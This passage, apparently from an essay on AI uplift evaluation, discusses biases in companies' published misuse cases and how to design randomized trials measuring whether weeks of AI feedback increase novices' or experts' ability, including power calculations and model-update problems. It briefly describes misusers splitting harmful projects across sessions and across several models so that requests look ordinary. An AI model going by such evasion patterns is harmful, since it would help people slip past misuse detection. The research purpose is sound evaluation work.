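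Companies also choose which cases to publish. Suppose 1,000 people each ask one worrying question and 10 people work on harmful projects for weeks. If a company publishes five cases of each kind, half of the published cases are long collaborations, even though these make up about 1% of the misuse. Anthropic chose its September cases for being notable and novel, so they show that long collaborations occur, but not how common they are. The 832 accounts likely underrepresent single questions too, because someone who asks one question rarely leaves enough detail for an analyst to classify.

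Long projects could be either underrepresented or overrepresented among detected cases of misuse. Misuse spread over many sessions is harder to recognize, because each request can look ordinary on its own. But a long project also gives a company more chances to notice it, and Anthropic says the espionage campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

Even a complete record from one company may cover only part of a project. OpenAI reported in 2025 that attackers increasingly appeared to use several AI models. The person who worked with Claude on 12 versions of military software also ran another model on an internal network. Someone who seems to have asked Claude a single question may therefore have spent weeks discussing the same problem with other models.

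Messages per account can also greatly overstate how much one person collaborated with an AI, because several people may share an account. The grant application came through an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, but the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and the application took one of them about an hour.

The largest gap in these records is usually the outcome. A conversation can end because the advice worked, because the user gave up or because the company closed the account. Bans also cut the record short, so a project that would have lasted six months may appear as three weeks of messages. Users' claims about their results are uncertain evidence, and OpenAI says it cannot verify how much money scammers claimed to have made. Google can sometimes see more. CyberInsider reports that Google's findings draw on investigations by Mandiant,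 its incident-response business, as well as activity on Google's platforms. Investigators working for a victim can establish what an attacker reached and took, which often can't be determined from a chat record alone.

AI labs have not shown the same kind of outcome for biological research. By contrast, Anthropic found that the Yemen group had already built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude, so a ban could not remove it. Unlike the consultants' gains from ChatGPT, software remains useful after people lose access to the model that helped write it. Records that end when an account is closed can therefore understate how long the help lasts.

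The companies have an interest in how these cases look. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public. The finding that safeguards pushed a researcher onto weaker models reflects well on Anthropic, although the company also published cases in which its safeguards let worrying work through. Outside researchers could check the companies' judgments if they were given a random sample of flagged projects, with the duration, the model used and any results the user reported. The sample would have no control group, but it could show how often misuse involves weeks of feedback.

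## How to design a study that runs over many sessions

Researchers need a purpose-built trial to find out whether weeks of feedback increase uplift, because records from company platforms have no control group and the trials described so far did not vary how long people worked with a model. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomized controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. Many of the difficulties the interviewees described come from the same trade-off, in which longer and freer use of AI is closer to real life but gives participants more chances to share what they learn with the other group or to break the rules.

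### Choices to make before the first session

The length of a study matters mainly because it limits how many times people can try something, see the result and try again. A student measuring protein in milk gets a reading in minutes and could fit ten rounds into an afternoon. In Active Site's cloning task, sequencing results took up to a day, so ten rounds could take two working weeks. It makes sense to choose the number of rounds before the number of weeks. Participants also drop out over extra weeks. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 people left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not finishing. If people without AI get discouraged and leave sooner, that rule will make AI look more useful.

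A study can link its tasks, so that participants carry their own product from one stage to the next, or separate them, so that everyone starts each stage with working materials. Linking is more realistic because mistakes carry forward, but a hard early stage can leave most people unable to continue. Active Site separated most of its tasks but required participants to pass pipetting before starting the others. So few passed at first that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day, and they let anyone still failing after ten days move on. As a compromise, a study can link the stages, record each failure, and give anyone who fails a working product for the next stage. This gives a success rate for every stage and the share of people who completed them all without a replacement product.

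Unlimited attempts are realistic, but they make it hard to separate skill from persistence. A cap, such as the two attempts allowed at Los Alamos, gives everyone the same number of chances but may stop people just as feedback begins to help. If researchers allow unlimited attempts and record the result of each one, they can later estimate what the results would have been under a cap. The estimate will be imperfect, because people who know they have only two attempts are likely to prepare more carefully.

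The right amount of training in AI use depends on what the study is for. Active Site gave every participant four hours. One of Paskov's interviewees, who worked at an AI company, thought a complete beginner might get little from a model now but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Another pointed out that trials measure how well people use a model today, while safety decisions often depend on how well they will use it a few years after release. Researchers could randomly assign some AI users to a few hours of training and others to several days, though this would require more participants. In Active Site's trial, previous experience with AI made no clear difference to how much AI helped with cell culture (P = 0.12), but the trial was too small for a reliable answer.

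An attacker would probably also work in the evenings. Active Site's participants could not, because the study banned them from studying outside its sessions, but the ban also reduced the risk that the control arm would use a chatbot at home. Paskov's interviewees suggested lending participants locked-down laptops, keeping the groups on different schedules, and offering an amnesty at the end so participants can admit to breaking the rules. Rewards for success make participants try harder, as an attacker would, but they also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

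Final success is the outcome most relevant to risk, but it yields the least data when few people finish. Measuring how far each person got uses everyone's results. Active Site's registered milestones came too late in each task to distinguish good early progress from almost none, which is one reason the researchers later divided the tasks into steps. A study would be more convincing if it registered the steps in advance and required a measurable result at each one, such as a correct reading, rather than a request for supplies. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage, which could show whether AI changes how novices react to errors.

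### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study of a given size will detect a real effect. Active Site estimated from pilot simulations that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of AI users would finish the three core tasks. To detect that difference with 90% power, it needed about 75 people per group.

The odds ratio is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it. Active Site expected odds of 0.188/0.812, or 0.23, in the control arm and 0.404/0.596, or 0.68, with AI. The odds ratio is therefore 2.9, while the risk ratio (0.404/0.188) is 2.1. The two ratios are close when success is rare, and the difference between them grows as success becomes more common.

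In the trial, only 5 of the 76 people in the control arm (6.6%) finished. At that rate, 12.3% of AI users would finish if the odds ratio were 2, and 17.4% if it were 3. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* puts the trial's power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have missed the effect about 64% of the time.

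Active Site had planned for an odds ratio of about 3, but power fell from 90% to 73% because far fewer people finished than expected. By the standard formula, restoring 90% power would take about 150 people per group for an odds ratio of 3, and about 440 for an odds ratio of 2. These figures are rough, since five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 14%.

Long chains of tasks make this problem more likely because forecasting errors multiply. Suppose researchers expect people in the control arm to succeed at each of five steps 60% of the time, so they expect 7.8% to finish all five. If the true rate is 50% per step, only 3.1% finish. An effect that is easy to detect at a single step can also be hard to detect over a whole chain. In the table below, AI raises the success rate from 60% to 80% at any step where it helps. The last column gives the number of people needed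 for 90% power with the one-sided test in Active Site's plan.

| Outcome | Control arm | With AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, where AI helps | 60% | 80% | 86 |
| Five steps, with AI helping at all of them | 7.8% | 33% | 40 |
| Five steps, with AI helping at only one | 7.8% | 10.4% | 2,100 |

If AI helps at every step, a chain of steps makes the effect easier to detect because the small gains multiply. If AI helps at only one step, failures at the other four hide most of the benefit. Active Site's result was closer to the second case, since AI users had their clearest lead in cell culture and none in cloning. Researchers rarely know beforehand which case they face, so they need enough participants to analyze single steps as well as the whole chain.

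Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control arm can finish. This is good advice if AI adds a fixed number of percentage points to the success rate, because detecting a rise from 0% to 10% takes about 77 people per group, while detecting a rise from 45% to 55% takes more than 400. But if AI multiplies the odds of success, a nearly impossible task is a poor choice, because doubling very low odds adds very few successes. Large pilots are the best protection against choosing the wrong task, and Active Site's researchers now recommend them.

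Many studies are smaller than these calculations would require. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and a 20% success rate in the control group, a study would have 90% power only if AI raised success to about 45%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends requiring a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. That would increase the number of people needed in the tests above by about three-quarters.

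Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer detailed observation to formal tests. They suggest making the AI group about as large as one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so 100 people if that chance is 1%. The chance of giving up may be unrelated to how often AI makes a difference, so it is a weak basis for choosing a sample size. A group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one person with an outcome that affects 1% of people. Observers could learn a lot from a person who succeeded, but without a comparison they couldn't tell whether AI had caused the success.

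### Models that change during the study

Active Site gave its AI group new models as they came out. GPT-5 was available for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last 5. Everyone in the group got each model on the same day, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. However, the result applies to a changing set of models.

Developers also change models without announcing it. A researcher working on a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. A longer study is more likely to run into an update like this, which affects some participants more than others if they start on different dates.

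The simplest remedy is to freeze the model, so that everyone uses the same version throughout. The developer has to agree to keep that version available with the same tools and safety filters. Freezing gives the clearest estimate, but the estimate soon becomes outdated. Active Site finished its study in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, so the results would have been six months old when they were published even if the models had not changed during the study.

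Continuous recruitment keeps the evidence more current. Righetti, writing for METR, suggests that when policymakers need constant evidence, a trial could keep adding participants as new models appear. The control arm would need new participants too, because the websites people use and their familiarity with AI both change over time. Only the people who joined while a model was current would test it, and they might be too few for a reliable result.

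Another option is to compare two models on one fixed task, as METR did in its pilot with a fine-tuning script. Everyone gets AI, so nobody refuses to take part for fear of having to work without it. But the comparison cannot measure uplift, and two good models may differ only slightly. If one model's users succeed 20% of the time and the other's 30%, a trial needs about 320 people per group for 90% power. Companies that release a model to customers in stages could produce similar comparisons at little extra cost if they randomly choose who gets it first.

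Rerunning recorded prompts requires no new participants, and researchers can do it on the day a model comes out. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which researchers run one or more large trials, find the points at which AI helped or misled people, and turn those points into a test for later models, using text, audio and video. Such a test can track the quality of a model's advice, but not what a novice does with it. It may be most useful for deciding when another trial is worth running. If a new model correctly answers most of the questions on which older ones misled participants, the old trial is no longer a good guide.

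### Trials twice a year

Righetti argues that developers should keep running benchmarks on every new model before release, while separate teams run an in-depth trial about every six months. Each trial could cover several models, and the teams would use the results to check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to risk.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, and notes that most such benchmarks stop being informative within months, once models beat the experts. Righetti sees staffing as the main barrier. The trial took more than a year for a team of four, and few people have experience recruiting novices, running a laboratory for them and searching hundreds of pages of chat for bad advice.

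Most of a trial's cost is fixed, and Righetti considers it straightforward to add another AI model once the trial has its participants. But each model needs enough users of its own. If a trial splits 77 AI users among three models, each model has about 26 users, far too few to compare the models on a task that 5% of people finish.

The plan also depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. Righetti accepts a few months of higher risk in that case, as long as misuse is unlikely in the meantime. Righetti does not accept it for releases that cannot be undone, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that define it), because the company cannot recall the copies. Safeguards take months to develop, so Righetti also wants companies to have them ready before a trial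 shows they are needed.

Even for a hosted model, tighter safeguards cannot undo help that people have already received, such as the offline simulation toolkit that the group in Yemen built. Six months between trials is also a long gap, because at the doubling rate METR reports, models' time horizon on software tasks would roughly triple in that time. If each trial then took six months to publish, as Active Site's did, some decisions would rest on year-old evidence. Publishing the main results first and the detailed analysis later would shorten that delay.

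*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a much less expensive approach, which is to have software engineers do about 50 short tasks with each new model and compare their times with estimates of how long the work would take without AI. This would cost roughly $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. Nobody in the study would do the tasks without AI, so the result depends on the accuracy of the estimates, and METR's experienced developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. Because the tasks would average one hour, the study would also miss effects that build up over weeks.

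### Novices or experts

Some critics think researchers who run trials with novices are studying the wrong people. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they may be able to use a new model's abilities before novices can. By the time a trial finds large uplift among novices, experts might have had dangerous help for years. Skilled people have also carried out or attempted biological attacks, and the biology cases Anthropic published involved working scientists.

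The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every expert, and both are equally likely to attempt serious harm. If AI raises an expert's chance of success from 10% to 20%, and a novice's from zero to 0.01%, it adds the same number of successes in each group. This is a reason to worry about novices, but no novice trial of realistic size could detect a change of 0.01 percentage points. Novice trials are better suited to finding out whether AI can make ordinary people competent at laboratory work, which would be a much larger change.

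Experts are harder to study because they are few, expensive, and very different from one another. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. The performance gap between a scientist three years out of a doctorate and a professor with 20 years in the field could be larger than the improvement either gets from AI. One solution is for each expert to do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but learning carries over from one task to the other, as in METR's developer trials. The method therefore suits short tasks better than long collaborations.

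Experts who already depend on AI may also refuse to work without it. One developer in METR's follow-up trial completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, as a study of extended collaboration would have to do. But METR expects this would discourage even more people from taking part and make effects harder to detect.

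Success is also harder to define. In a trial of novices, researchers can check whether a person has completed a known procedure, but an expert's contribution to new research may take months to judge, and the judges may disagree. The ethical problem is more serious. Researchers can replace a known dangerous procedure with a harmless one that needs similar skills, but a realistic test of whether participants can design something new and dangerous could lead them to do it. They would remember the design afterwards, and a detailed paper could pass it on to others.

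Trials of experts should use research problems that are harmless whatever the outcome, even if this makes it harder to draw conclusions about weapons work. Independent reviewers should decide before a trial starts what the researchers may publish. Active Site had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security specialists that authorized publication, though two of the trial's funders each had a representative on it. Paskov's interviewees suggested giving full details only to approved readers. A practical next step might be to recruit people with a year or two of laboratory experience, because they are easier to find than senior scientists and can attempt established procedures whose results are easy to check.

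### A proposal for testing length directly

The following design is a proposal that no one appears to have run. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, all attempting the same harmless task. Each person would have eight hours, with or without AI, either in a single session or in eight one-hour sessions spread over four weeks.

The task could be a harder version of the milk problem. Participants would write a procedure for measuring protein correctly with equipment and supplies that have several hidden faults. They would prepare samples, and a technician would read them overnight. People with eight sessions would see their results at the start of the next session, while people with one session would never see any. Participants should be able to find some faults from the instrument's log and the supplied documents, so that people with one session have a reasonable chance. At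 the end, technicians would follow each procedure to check whether it works, without knowing which group it came from.

The study should measure how much the gap in success rates between AI users and the control arm changes when people have many sessions instead of one. In the invented milk results at the start of this discussion, the gap either stayed at 10 percentage points or grew to 35. Success could also double in both arms, from 20% with AI and 10% without it in one session to 40% and 20% in eight. The risk difference would then double to 20 points while the risk ratio stayed at 2.0, so one researcher could report that uplift doubled and another that it did not change. The team would therefore have to register its main measure in advance. The risk difference is better for estimating how many more people could succeed with AI.

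Detecting a change in a gap takes more people than detecting the gap itself. A two-sided test with 90% power would need about 106 people per group, or 424 in all, if the gap grew to 35 points as in the milk example, and about 680 per group if it grew only to 20. But each person would work for only eight hours, so the smaller version would use about 3,400 hours of participants' time, compared with the nearly 24,000 that Active Site scheduled. Scoring how accurately each procedure measures protein, instead of only whether it works, could reduce the number of people needed.

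Cheating would be most damaging in the control group with eight sessions. Its members would have four weeks to describe the problem to a chatbot at home. This would narrow the gap between the groups and make feedback seem less important for uplift than it is. Researchers would also need to keep the model unchanged and spread the single sessions across the same four weeks. Otherwise a model update, or a news story about a useful new way of prompting, could affect one length of study more than the other.

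People who attend eight sessions get time to rest and think between them, as well as feedback. Two more groups, one with AI and one without, could attend eight sessions but receive no readings. If these groups did no better than the single-session groups, feedback would be the likely cause of any larger gap between the AI and non-AI groups that did receive readings.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. In the AI-alone condition, the model could attempt the task once from the written description and several more times with readings returned after each attempt. Researchers could then see how well a short automated test predicts what people achieve with the same model. To check whether short tests rank models correctly, they would have to assign AI users to different models and recruit enough people for each. Before the trial begins,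 a developer that uses short tests to clear models for lighter safeguards could state how large a change in uplift would lead it to stop doing so.
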